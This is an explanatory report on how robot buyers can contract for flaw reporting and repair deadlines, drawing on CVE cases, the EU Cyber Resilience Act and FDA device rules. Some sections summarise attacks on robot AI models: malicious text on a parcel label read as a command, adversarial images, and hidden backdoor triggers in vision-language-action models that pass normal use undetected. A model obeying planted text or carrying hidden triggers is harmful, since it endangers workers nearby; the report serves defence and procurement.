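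A researcher using the name chenpinji reported this flaw in December 2025. LeRobot's team acknowledged it in January and said it would have to rewrite almost all of that part of the code. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, explained that LeRobot had mostly been a research tool, so security in deployed systems had not been a strong focus. The public record, CVE-2026-25874, appeared on 23 April 2026, when there was still no fix. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* said a fix would come in version 0.6.0.

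Hugging Face released that version, 0.6.0, in July. Its announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), covers new models and faster data loading but does not mention the flaw. Nine days later, OSV's vulnerability database entry, *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), still listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version and named no fixed one. Version 0.6.0 may well contain the repair, but a customer could not confirm that from either document.

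The release also replaced GR00T N1.5 with N1.7. Hugging Face tells users who still need N1.5 to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1, which has the flaw. A warehouse with a model fine-tuned from N1.5 would have to move to a new base model, keep the vulnerable server, or pay its integrator to patch the old version. A useful warning of this choice would have come months earlier, while the warehouse could still plan the fine-tuning.

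### AI agents that look for flaws

Finding such flaws now takes much less time. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the product names of three consumer robots and had it look for security flaws while people guided it and stepped in for safety. In about seven hours, it helped find 38 flaws in a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. The researchers estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours.

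Most of the flaws were basic. Every lawnmower of that model had the same built-in password. Starting from one machine, the agent reached the maker's server, found 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. The exoskeleton accepted connections from any Bluetooth device in range, and some of its commands control the motors.

The comparison of hours is rough, because the researchers did not run a controlled trial, and most of them work for or with Alias Robotics, which sells robot security. They also had no working demonstration of two of the exoskeleton flaws. But even a much smaller saving would change what a buyer can ask for. If a search takes a day, a vendor or integrator can run one every quarter instead of waiting for an outsider to report a flaw.

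Vendors often respond poorly when outside researchers report flaws. The exoskeleton's maker, Hypershell, replied that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by one of the study's co-authors, notes that four of six robot vendors responded to a similar round of reports in 2017, and that two promised repairs and never made them. The study's researchers did not request CVE numbers for the 38 flaws they found because they think the system does little to get products repaired. A vendor that watched only the CVE catalogue would therefore have missed all 38.

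### Weaknesses in what the model has learned

An attacker can change what a robot does without breaking into its software. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, give the example of malicious text placed in a robot's surroundings, which the camera reads correctly and the model treats as a command. In the warehouse, that text could be on a parcel label.

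In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) cut VLAs' success rate on simulated tasks by up to 100 percent by manipulating their input images. Gong and colleagues also cite experiments in which people used prompts to make robots run by language models take harmful actions, including the four-legged Unitree Go2.

Hidden triggers are harder for a buyer to discover. In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) planted triggers in VLAs. The triggers worked in almost every trial, and without them the models performed nearly as well as before. The warehouse could watch its arms complete 20,000 tasks without discovering a trigger that appeared in none of them, so it has to rely on the vendor to disclose any sign that someone tampered with the training data or the published weights.

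Manipulated inputs need a different rule, because researchers can probably fool any current model with enough effort. The contract could require the vendor to warn customers when someone shows that an input makes the model move a robot dangerously and could plausibly occur at a customer's site. The warning should also go to customers using other versions with the same visual encoder, since those versions probably share the weakness. The integrator would then test the input on the warehouse's own copy of the model.

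It is unclear how often anyone attacks robots in this way outside a laboratory. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks, most of which target what the robot perceives or the step that turns a decision into action. They stress that such counts measure researchers' attention, not real incidents. This gives buyers a good reason not to pay for a defence against every published attack, but requiring the supplier to pass on warnings costs much less.

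### Unsafe behaviour with no attacker

The definition should cover the crushed bottles, as well as an arm that misreads an instruction and reaches into a space reserved for people. The fleet may fail hundreds of tasks in a day, and no one can require a warning about each, so the definition needs two tests. The first covers single events that could injure someone: any unplanned contact with a person, any entry into a reserved space, and any case in which only the protective stop prevented contact. The second covers damage that happens more often than an agreed rate.

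The threshold for the rate test has to allow for chance variation. Suppose the arms normally crush one item in 10,000 tasks, which is two a day or 14 a week. An alarm set at 15 a week would often go off when nothing had changed. An alarm set at 24 would go off falsely about once in 100 weeks, and if the true rate doubled, it would have about an 80 percent chance of going off in the first week. The parties can calculate such a threshold for each kind of damage once they have a few weeks of counts.

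### What CVE numbers and CVSS scores leave out

A CVE record lists a product, the affected versions and, ideally, the version that fixes the flaw. This format works for the LeRobot server and for a trigger hidden in one published file of weights. It works badly for a model that can be fooled by a label or that grips too hard. Each customer's fine-tuned copy may behave differently, the fault may appear once in thousands of tasks, and the next version may make it rarer without removing it.

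CVSS rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, taking into account how an attacker reaches the system and how the attack affects the secrecy, integrity and availability of its data and functions. A flaw that involves no attacker therefore has no sensible score. Version 4.0 has an optional field for physical safety, but it does not change the score. CVE Program's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026) gives the flaw it describes a score of 9.3, but leaves the safety field undefined and rates the effect on connected systems as "none", although the connected system may be a robot arm.

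Experts also disagree about severity scores for ordinary software flaws. For the later data-unpacking fault in GR00T, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33183* (2025) gives 7.8 and the Zero Day Initiative gives 9.8. In 2018, IOActive helped develop a separate scoring system for robots that accounts for safety and surroundings. A contract can use CVE numbers to identify software flaws, but it should rank all flaws by the harm they could do to a person at the site. The parties will also need that ranking when they set repair deadlines.

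### How medical device makers handle incidents

Makers of medical devices already have to look for harm that no attacker caused. This is part of postmarket surveillance, a manufacturer's continuing duty to collect and act on evidence about a product in use. If a nurse complains that an infusion pump has delivered too much of a drug, the manufacturer must record the complaint, however it arrives, and decide whether to investigate. If it decides not to, it must write down why.

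The investigation has to establish whether the pump may have contributed to harm. In the United States, the manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It has five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for such a report. In the EU, the manufacturer has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two for a serious threat to public health. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

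The US rule on malfunctions is the most useful one for robots because it covers near misses. If an arm swings toward a worker and the protective stop halts it before anyone is hurt, the same malfunction may still happen again.

Manufacturers must also look for trends. EU rules require manufacturers to report when less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or severe, even if no single incident would need a report. The manufacturer then decides on corrective action, such as new software, a changed instruction or a recall, and must warn the device's users. US hospitals must tell the manufacturer about deaths and serious injuries within 10 working days. The manufacturer of a robot model also needs this kind of information from the people who run it.

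The system works less well for AI. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that use machine learning. They judged that 108 might involve the AI and that another 148, about a third of the total, contained too little information to tell. If a warehouse reports "arm dropped box" without the model version or the camera images, a reader will likewise be unable to tell whether the model played a part.

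### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that contain software or connect to a network. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and most of its other duties follow on 11 December 2027. These duties fall on the manufacturer, which includes any firm that assembles bought-in parts and sells the result under its own name. The integrator is probably the manufacturer of the warehouse's robot arms.

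According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, two events require a report. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor is using it. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security. Freshfields, another law firm, says severe incidents include those that could harm the product's ability to protect important functions. A robot arm's control over its movement seems to be such a function.

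The manufacturer reports to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. It must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller account, including any protective measures, within 72 hours. Both periods start when it becomes aware of the event, which under European Commission guidance is when an initial assessment gives reasonable certainty. A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, to an extent that depends on the risk.

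These duties apply to arms sold before the Act took effect, and they continue after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited. The CVE record for LeRobot noted a demonstration of the flaw in April, not an attack, so on that evidence the 24-hour duty would not have applied even if it had been in force. The duties concern security, so they do not cover the bottle-crushing arm.

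If attackers exploit a flaw in a bought-in component, the manufacturer of the finished product must report it, unless the flaw cannot be exploited or has not been exploited in that product. From December 2027, the manufacturer must also handle the flaw and tell whoever maintains the component. An integrator may therefore have to report a flaw to the authorities in a model it did not train. Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to require suppliers by contract to notify them of component flaws, and to expect business customers to ask for the same.

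The model vendor's own duties depend on how it supplies the model. The introductory text of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers remote processing only if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer designed the software or had it designed. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a general-purpose service from another firm normally doesn't qualify, while one built to the manufacturer's specifications does. The Act would then cover a robot that calls Google's standard planner, but not the planner itself. The Commission finalised its guidance on 27 July 2026, so an integrator should check its arrangement against the final text.

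If a downloadable model is free and open-source, the Act treats it as a commercial product only if its original maker earns money from it. NVIDIA gives GR00T away but plans commercial support, which may make the model a commercial product. Firms that sustain open-source projects without selling them have lighter duties. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says these include reporting, to the extent that the firm takes part in a product's development.

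### Drafting the duty to find and report flaws

The Act expressly allows any buyer to set stricter terms for what it buys. The warehouse's contract with its integrator should first list the sources the integrator must watch: the CVE catalogue, the vendor's security pages and code changes, the public issue lists where people first report flaws in tools such as LeRobot, and new research on the base model. The integrator should also accept reports from outside researchers at a published address. If the vendor signs a contract of its own, it should do the same for its models.

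Monitoring for flaws is only useful if the parties know what is inside the robot. "GR00T N1.5" is too vague for a component list, because only some commits include NVIDIA's later fix. The list should give the exact commit, a digital fingerprint of the weights, and the versions of the fine-tuning data and the program that serves the model. It should also cover tools that never run on the robot. heise online's *Security gaps* reports a critical flaw in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, a robotics framework, that could let malicious code into a system. If an integrator trains models on that system, an attacker might be able to alter the weights before they reach the warehouse.

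In return, the warehouse has to share evidence. For each reportable event, it could send the model version, the instruction, the camera images from the 30 seconds around the event, the movement the model proposed and what the protective stop did. It should also send the weekly number of tasks, because ten crushed bottles could be a high or low failure rate depending on that number. The images will show workers, so the contract should require blurred faces, a deletion date and a ban on other uses. If the planner is a hosted Google model, the warehouse must send these records separately and permit their use for repairs, which Google's standard terms do not provide for.

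The parties will argue most about when the notice periods start. A vendor will want them to start when its engineers have confirmed the flaw, but that would let the vendor delay the deadlines by delaying the investigation. The buyer should ask for them to start when anyone at the vendor whose job includes support, safety or security receives information that makes a flaw reasonably likely. The first notice can then be short and tentative. The following periods, based on the Act and the medical rules, would be a reasonable opening position.

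| What the vendor or integrator has learned | First notice | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is exploiting a flaw, or the robot has injured a person | 24 hours | 48 hours after the first notice |
| The model's behaviour could injure someone, including near misses | 2 working days | 10 days |
| A software flaw or learned weakness that nobody has exploited | 5 working days | When a fix or workaround exists, and after 30 days at the latest |
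| Damage above the agreed rate | 10 working days | With the next monthly figures |

The 48-hour limit leaves the integrator time to meet its own 72-hour deadline under the Act, which starts when the integrator becomes aware of the attack.

Vendors can fairly object to giving early notice of software flaws, because the more they tell customers about an unrepaired flaw, the more likely an attacker is to hear of it. In the first notice, they can therefore leave out how the flaw works and state only which component has it and what to do in the meantime. For the LeRobot server, advice to cut it off from the rest of the network would have been enough to lower the risk during the months without a fix. The objection is weak when the flaw is an arm that crushes bottles, because secrecy then mainly protects the vendor's reputation.

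The same notice should go to every customer with the affected model, without naming the customer that reported the problem. A fault that appears once in a million tasks would occur in this warehouse about every 50 days, and the staff might well dismiss it as chance. Across 100 warehouses of the same size, it would occur about twice a day. Only the vendor, or an integrator with many customers, can see that pattern, and only if it counts all its customers' reports together.

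When model weights are downloaded, as GR00T's are, no vendor has a full list of users to notify. The integrator will have to do the monitoring and counting itself, and the warehouse should expect to pay for this.

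## How quickly a flaw must be fixed

If a contract gives the vendor 30 days to "fix" a critical flaw, the parties may disagree about what has to happen by day 30. The vendor may consider the flaw fixed when it puts a new version on its download page, but the warehouse operator will consider it fixed only when all 40 arms run that version and still do their jobs. Getting from the first point to the second can take three firms several weeks, so the contract needs a separate deadline for each step.

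### Six clocks

| Step | Finished when | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the report | Someone has reproduced the fault or ruled it out | The integrator for the fine-tuned copy; the vendor for the base model |
| Warn the buyer | The warehouse has the notice | The vendor, then the integrator |
| Supply temporary protection | The arms run under a measure that lowers the risk | The integrator designs it; the warehouse applies it |
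| Release the fix | A repaired version exists for this robot | The vendor or the integrator, depending on which part is faulty |
| Validate it on the robot | The warehouse's own arms pass the agreed tests | The integrator and the warehouse |
| Install it | Every affected arm runs the fix | The warehouse, unless the vendor or robot maker can push updates |

Some of these time limits can overlap. The vendor can warn the warehouse before confirming the report, and the staff can switch off an arm that has swung toward someone before anybody knows why.

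If each later deadline starts running only when the previous step ends, no firm misses its deadline because another was late. But a week's delay at each step could leave an arm unrepaired for a month longer than intended. The contract should therefore also set an overall limit, counted from the first report. An integrator will resist this where it depends on a vendor that owes it nothing, such as NVIDIA under its standard licences. The integrator can still accept a limit for the steps it controls, including temporary protection.

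With a hosted model, the robots may be using a new version before the warehouse has tested it.

### Deadlines for medical devices in the United States

FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) contains the most developed public deadlines for this kind of repair. It is guidance, so manufacturers may use another method that satisfies the law. FDA asks them to judge each security flaw by how easily someone could exploit it and how badly a patient could be hurt as a result. It suggests five levels of harm, from temporary discomfort to death. An injury becomes "serious" when it needs professional medical treatment.

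The manufacturer then has to classify the risk as controlled if the remaining chance of patient harm is acceptably low, or uncontrolled if it is not. FDA wants a definite answer even in borderline cases. In one of its examples, a flaw lets an outsider read but not change patient records in a laboratory analyser's database. The manufacturer treats this risk as controlled because a loss of privacy does not count as patient harm for this purpose. If a stranger could reprogram a pacemaker, the risk is uncontrolled, even if nobody is known to have tried.

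Manufacturers must normally report to FDA when they correct an uncontrolled risk. FDA does not intend to enforce that duty if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

1. Nobody knows of a death or serious adverse event linked to the flaw.
2. Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, the manufacturer tells customers about it and its possible effects, identifies temporary protections and draws up a repair plan.
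3. Within 60 days of learning of it, the manufacturer fixes the flaw, validates the change and distributes the fix.
4. The manufacturer actively takes part in an organisation through which firms share information about such flaws.

The 30- and 60-day deadlines are therefore conditions for avoiding a report. A manufacturer that needs 70 days must report the correction, but FDA also warns that a device left with an uncontrolled risk may break the law. A robot contract could use a similar incentive, such as requiring an integrator that misses either deadline to pay for an independent engineer to review its repair plan.

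Both periods start when the manufacturer learns of the flaw, so time spent investigating it counts toward both. The 60 days include the manufacturer's validation of the fix, but not the time a hospital takes to install it.

In one FDA example, a manufacturer does not yet have a patch for a flaw that affects how its device works. Within 30 days, it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks, which brings the risk under control. It decides that disconnection is not workable in the long term and distributes a patch within 60 days.

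Congress added a binding duty in December 2022 with section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code). It applies when a manufacturer seeks FDA's permission to sell a device whose software can connect to the internet and could be open to attack. The manufacturer must provide updates that fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on "a reasonably justified regular cycle" and critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible out of cycle".

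The section doesn't specify a number of days, so FDA's 60 days remains the most useful figure. In February 2026, FDA issued new guidance on applications to sell devices. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes it as a supplement to the postmarket guidance.

The two cycles would suit the warehouse because it could plan staff and spare robot arms for a quarterly update and interrupt work only for flaws that might injure someone. The vendor would have to explain why a quarter is a reasonable interval.

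FDA's method can cover an arm that misbehaves without an attacker if its first question is changed to how often the behaviour occurs. The warehouse can often answer that from its own counts. Where there are no data, FDA accepts a reasonable worst-case estimate or the assumption that the event will happen.

### One flaw ranked by score and by injury

CVE-2026-8153 is a flaw in PolyScope 5, the control software for robot arms made by the Danish company Universal Robots. These arms often work close to people. The software's Dashboard Server lets other computers operate the arm. According to Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), an attacker who could reach this server over a network could run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10. The attack is simple, needs no action by a user, and can expose, alter or disable what is on the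 controller.

Suppose the warehouse's arms used this software. If the Dashboard Server were off, an attacker could not use the flaw, and the fix could wait for the next quarterly update. If it were on and any office computer could reach it, an attacker might move arms with people beside them, and the fix would be urgent. The published score is 9.8 in both cases. CVSS lets customers adjust a score for their own site, but if a contract simply refers to "flaws scored 9.0 or higher", the published score would still apply.

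The urgent case is realistic. Vera Mens, who found the flaw, told SecurityWeek in *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that the networks these arms use are often not divided into separate zones, so an attacker who gets into one part may reach the rest. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in its entry in GCVE's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), classes the attack as one that can be automated, so an attacker could repeat it across a site with 40 identical arms. The warehouse's separate protective stop would reduce the danger, though the integrator should check that an attacker with access to the controller could not interfere with it.

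A flaw can also be dangerous without having a CVSS score. Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (March 2026) described network services that kept running although the robot's screen showed them as disabled. Some accepted outside commands even while a worker stood next to the arm, guiding it with a handheld control. An accident would also have required someone to open a network port by hand and an outside party to connect. Universal Robots considered this unlikely and had no reports of it happening, but warned that "serious injury or death can result". The notice contains no CVSS score, so a contract based only on scores would set no deadline for fixing this flaw.

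### How two robot makers performed

Universal Robots had a fix long before it explained why customers needed it. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, fixed its own servers fairly quickly, but owners of its G1 EDU humanoid had trouble finding out which software version was safe.

| Event | Universal Robots, CVE-2026-8153 | Unitree G1 EDU, CVE-2026-76639 and CVE-2026-76640 |
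|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Date not published | May 2026 for the server fault |
| Fix on the maker's servers | Not needed | Between 1 July and 6 August 2026 |
| Fix for the robot | 19 March 2026 | 1 September 2026, according to the researcher |
| Publication | CVE record on 8 May 2026; maker's advisory on 11 May | 27 August 2026 |

Universal Robots included the repair for CVE-2026-8153 in version 5.25.1, 53 days before publishing its advisory. *Release note Software version 5.25.x* (Universal Robots, 2026) lists only "Security fixes", among the bug fixes for the screen interface. This silence is defensible because it gave customers time to update before attackers knew where to look, but customers who did not know about a critical flaw had less reason to hurry. The safety notice partly made up for this by telling customers with versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, five days after the release, to install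 5.25.1 for the other fault. CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026), published on 14 May, records no known public exploitation of CVE-2026-8153.

The repair also came with changes to how the arms move. Version 5.25.1 altered force control, which governs how hard an arm pushes, and changed its settings on two models. It also let users switch off a safety function that limits clamping by the robot's wrist. Customers who had skipped version 5.25.0 received that release's changes as well. Version 5.25.0 inverted the signals the robot sends over PROFIsafe, a system that carries safety messages between machines, and Universal Robots called this "a breaking change to all existing field installations". Those customers therefore had to adapt their safety equipment if they used PROFIsafe, even if they wanted only the security repair.

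The warehouse should ask for urgent repairs as separate patches to the version it already runs. A vendor cannot patch every old version, but it could reasonably patch the current release and the one before.

For customers who couldn't update at once, the May advisory recommended isolating the robot behind a firewall, limiting which computers could connect, or disabling the Dashboard Server. It's unclear whether disabling the server worked on every version, because the March notice had said that some disabled services, which it didn't name, kept running in versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0. The firewall did work, so closing the port was safer. An integrator should test a temporary protection before relying on it, just as it would test a fix.

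The Unitree case involved two repairs on different timelines. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains that the G1 accepted some Bluetooth messages from any nearby device. Unitree's servers would then decrypt a robot's secret key for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. The researcher, Olivier Laflamme, used the key to change the robot's Wi-Fi settings, then exploited a memory error to take full control of the computer that runs its movement. A hijacked G1 could attack another in Bluetooth range, although Laflamme tried this with only two robots.

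Unitree added the ownership check about two months after the report, and owners didn't have to do anything. This blocked the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it, but anyone who already had a robot's key could still use the remaining faults. Fixing those required new software on each robot. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that no accessible Unitree guidance confirmed a fixed version. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) later reported that, according to Laflamme, Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it.

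The severity scores for these flaws are a poor guide to urgency. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) rates the first, which an attacker reaches through the robot's chatbot service, at 8.7. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth flaw at 7.7, partly because the attack is more complex. But in a warehouse full of G1 robots, the Bluetooth flaw is probably more worrying, because an attack that uses it can spread from robot to robot. Unitree paid Laflamme $4,000 for the Bluetooth flaw and $1,000 for the other.

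Unitree had responded much less well a year earlier. Researchers began trying to report flaws in the spring of 2025, and the flaws were still unpatched when the researchers disclosed them publicly on 20 September, according to BeyondMachines, a security news site. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* places those flaws in the Bluetooth system for setting up Wi-Fi, the same part that Laflamme attacked in 2026. Fixing a reported flaw doesn't always remove the underlying design weakness, so the warehouse could ask for a wider review of any part that fails twice.

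It is often unclear whether a flaw in a robot has been fixed. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, published a database of known flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of 255 robot flaws, or about 50 percent, compared with 90 percent for AI software. The true share for robots may be higher, since makers sometimes repair flaws without announcing it. These figures don't show how long the fixes took, so they cannot support a particular deadline, but they do support requiring the vendor to state in writing which version contains the repair.

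### Why learned behaviour takes longer to repair

A flaw in a robot's foundation model can take longer to fix than a faulty line of server code, which a programmer can sometimes correct the same day they find it. If robot arms grip plastic bottles too hard, the integrator first has to find out whether the cause is the base model or the integrator's own fine-tuning. It then needs recordings of the right behaviour in the situations where the model fails. Because the model learns by imitation, a video of a crushed bottle is useful for diagnosis but is not a good training example.

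Collecting these situations can take up most of the time needed for a fix. If the fleet produces a fault twice a day, collecting 50 natural examples would take 25 days. The integrator can collect them faster by staging the situation, but only if it knows what triggers the fault. Otherwise, it may record hundreds of bottles under the wrong lighting and find in the next test that the fault remains.

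The training itself may take only hours or a few weeks, judging by the fine-tuning projects at Google DeepMind and Apptronik. But those projects taught a robot something new. Removing a rare fault without affecting thousands of good movements could take several attempts, and each one needs to be tested for regressions.

If the fault lies in the base model, the warehouse may have to wait months for the vendor's next release, while workers still have to stand next to robots running the old one. The integrator would then have to repeat its fine-tuning.

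### Temporary protections that can meet a short deadline

The integrator can usually make the robot safer long before it can improve the model. The simplest measure is to disable the skill that fails. If clear plastic bottles make up a tenth of the items, the warehouse will have to move 2,000 bottles a day by hand. At 100 an hour, that is 20 hours of work a day, which is expensive but possible for a few weeks.

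Lower speed helps when the danger is a collision. The energy of a moving arm is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

where $m$ is its moving mass and $v$ its speed, so halving the speed leaves a quarter of the energy and gives people more time to step away. It also reduces the number of tasks the arm can do, and it doesn't help the bottles, because the grip is just as strong. The robot's controller should enforce the limit. Telling the model to "move slowly" would leave the protection to the component that is at fault. The integrator should also try the limit on one arm first, since a model trained on fast movements may behave differently when the arm lags behind its commands.

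A separation barrier keeps people out of the area the arms can reach. It protects them from almost any dangerous movement, whatever caused it. But the warehouse may need several days to put up fences, and its staff will lose the use of some aisles. A temporary rule that people and arms use an aisle at different times can start the same day, if a lock or scanner enforces it.

If an update introduced the fault, returning to an older version is often the fastest response. The integrator needs a saved copy of the earlier weights and the software that ran them, and must check that the old version doesn't bring back a security flaw. The vendor may already have shut down the old version of a hosted planner.

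The contract should include, almost unchanged, a condition from FDA's guidance that a temporary protection must not create more risk than the flaw it addresses. For example, if a robot arm sometimes drops heavy boxes, having workers move them by hand could injure more people through back strain than the arm would have injured by dropping boxes on their feet.

The parties should choose these measures before delivery, when there is time to try them. *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026), a commentary by the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, lists open questions about AI-driven robots, including when the system should fall back to a safe state. A page in the warehouse contract could settle this for each skill by naming the measure, who may order it, and the switch or setting that applies it.

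### Whether a vendor can promise a date for retraining

Vendors object that nobody can know when a retrained model will be good enough, and they are right about the training. An engineer can estimate how long it takes to collect 200 recordings and run a script, but cannot promise that the resulting model will handle bottles correctly and still carry boxes. A strict deadline could also encourage the vendor to release a model that passes a narrow bottle test but is worse at other tasks.

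This is a reason to promise to lower the risk by a set date and leave the method open. The FDA takes this approach when it accepts a compensating control as a long-term solution, provided the remaining risk is acceptable. The integrator can make promises that don't depend on how well the retraining goes. It can promise that within five working days no arm will be able to enter an occupied aisle. It can also promise a dated plan for the retraining, a report every two weeks and test results for each attempt.

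The warehouse still needs a final date for the repair, because otherwise a temporary protection can become permanent. It bought arms that work at full speed, and a vendor under no pressure may leave them at half speed for a year. Setting a final date mainly means deciding who bears the cost of delay. After that date, the warehouse might pay less for the restricted arms or be free to return them. The integrator will probably raise its price to cover that risk, and a small integrator may be able to accept the risk only up to a fixed amount.

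The objection is much weaker for ordinary software, where the vendor usually knows what has to change. Repairs can still take longer than expected, as when LeRobot's team had to rewrite most of a component.

### Illustrative deadlines for the warehouse

The following figures are examples for the invented warehouse and do not come from any law or standard. A flaw's severity class depends on the worst likely result at this site, and "serious" means an injury that needs professional treatment, as FDA uses the term.

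| Worst likely result | Temporary protection | Software fix | Repair of learned behaviour | Validate and install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death, where an injury has occurred or someone is exploiting the flaw | Stop affected arms at once; protection that allows a restart within 3 days | 14 days | Plan in 10 days, repair in 60 | 7 days |
| Serious injury or death, where neither has happened | 5 working days | 30 days | Plan in 15 days, repair in 90 | 14 days |
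| Minor injury, or damage above the agreed rate | 15 working days | 60 days | Plan in 30 days, repair in 120 | 30 days |
| No likely injury and little damage | None | Next quarterly update | First quarterly update with a suitable retrained model | With that update |

All periods except those in the last column start when the integrator or vendor receives the first report. Those in the last column start when the warehouse receives the fix and its test results. Unlike Intrinsic's 15-day rule, they allow more time for less dangerous flaws. The warehouse may take longer if the arms stay under temporary protection, since the delay then costs it money without putting anyone at risk. If a fix fails validation, the repair period still runs from the first report.

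The crushed bottles belong in the third row, and an arm that reaches into an occupied aisle belongs in the second. CVE-2026-8153 would also belong in the second row if office computers could connect to the arms, but in the fourth if the Dashboard Server was off. If it was in the second row, the warehouse would have been entitled to a protection, such as a closed port, within five working days of the first report, even if the supplier wasn't ready to publish the flaw.

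## Testing an update before it reaches the robots

The warehouse's deadlines leave 7 to 30 days to validate and install a fix. In that time, the integrator and the warehouse have to find out whether the new version still does everything the old one did and whether it is more likely to hurt someone. They can't determine either from the vendor's average success rate or from a trial of a few dozen tasks, which is far too small.

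### How a better average can hide a regression

Suppose an update improves the arms' grip on clear plastic bottles, which make up 2,000 of the day's 20,000 items. The success rate for bottles rises from 80 to 98 percent, so 360 more of them reach their crates intact. But for heavy boxes, which make up another 1,000 items, it falls from 97 to 80 percent, so the arms fail with 170 more. The fleet's average success rate rises by almost one percentage point, and the vendor can truthfully announce an improvement, but the new failures are more dangerous than the ones the update prevents because a falling box can break a worker's foot.

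Updates to language models often raise overall accuracy but cause failures on problems the old version solved. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave old and new versions of small text models the same questions. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by 7.5 points, but the new model failed on 180 of the 3,437 problems the old one solved. From version 0.2 to 0.3 of a Mistral model, accuracy rose by 1.8 points, but the new version failed on 248 of the 449 problems the old one solved. The old versions may have solved some of these problems by luck.

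There is less evidence on robots, but it supports the same conclusion. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) reports on an add-on that corrects a robot model's movements. The researchers saved six copies of the add-on during one training run and tested each on the same 18 simulated tasks, with 100 attempts per task. For part of the run, average success stayed near 50 percent while results on individual tasks changed.

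A better way to compare versions is to run both on the same cases and count how many each one solves that the other fails. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test the effect of changes in a scene. Each of 14 robot models attempted 8,000 simulated cases twice, once with a change such as the target moving or a camera shifting. The robot's movements were identical in both runs until the change. The success rate of one model, MolmoAct2, fell by 13.4 percentage points. With the change, it failed 1,336 cases that it had solved without it, and solved 264 that it had failed. For an update, the warehouse would want the same two counts for the old and new versions, and someone should look at every case that only the old version solved.

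### Why a new base model means fine-tuning again

Fine-tuning adjustments are specific to the weights they started from. The vision-and-language component in NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 has a different design from the one in N1.6, so adjustments to the old component can't be applied to the new one. If two versions share a design, an integrator could try adding the old adjustments to the new weights, but changes that corrected the old model's behavior may not suit the new model.

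When the integrator repeats the fine-tuning, it can reuse the recorded demonstrations if it has kept them and the robot's cameras and gripper are the same. Recording demonstrations is often the expensive part of fine-tuning. For NVIDIA's apple-picking model, people recorded every one by steering the robot with a headset. The contract should require the integrator to keep its recordings and give the warehouse a copy. Otherwise, changing the base model or the integrator means recording the demonstrations again.

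Fine-tuning can also erase skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained the VLA π0.5 on five tasks, one after another, on a real robot arm. They scored each task from 0 to 100, with credit for partial completion. Models trained on a single task averaged 86.9, but the model trained on all five in turn averaged 31.4 and scored zero on the second task. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar loss in simulation, where training on new tasks cut success on earlier ones from 90.8 to 16.6 percent.

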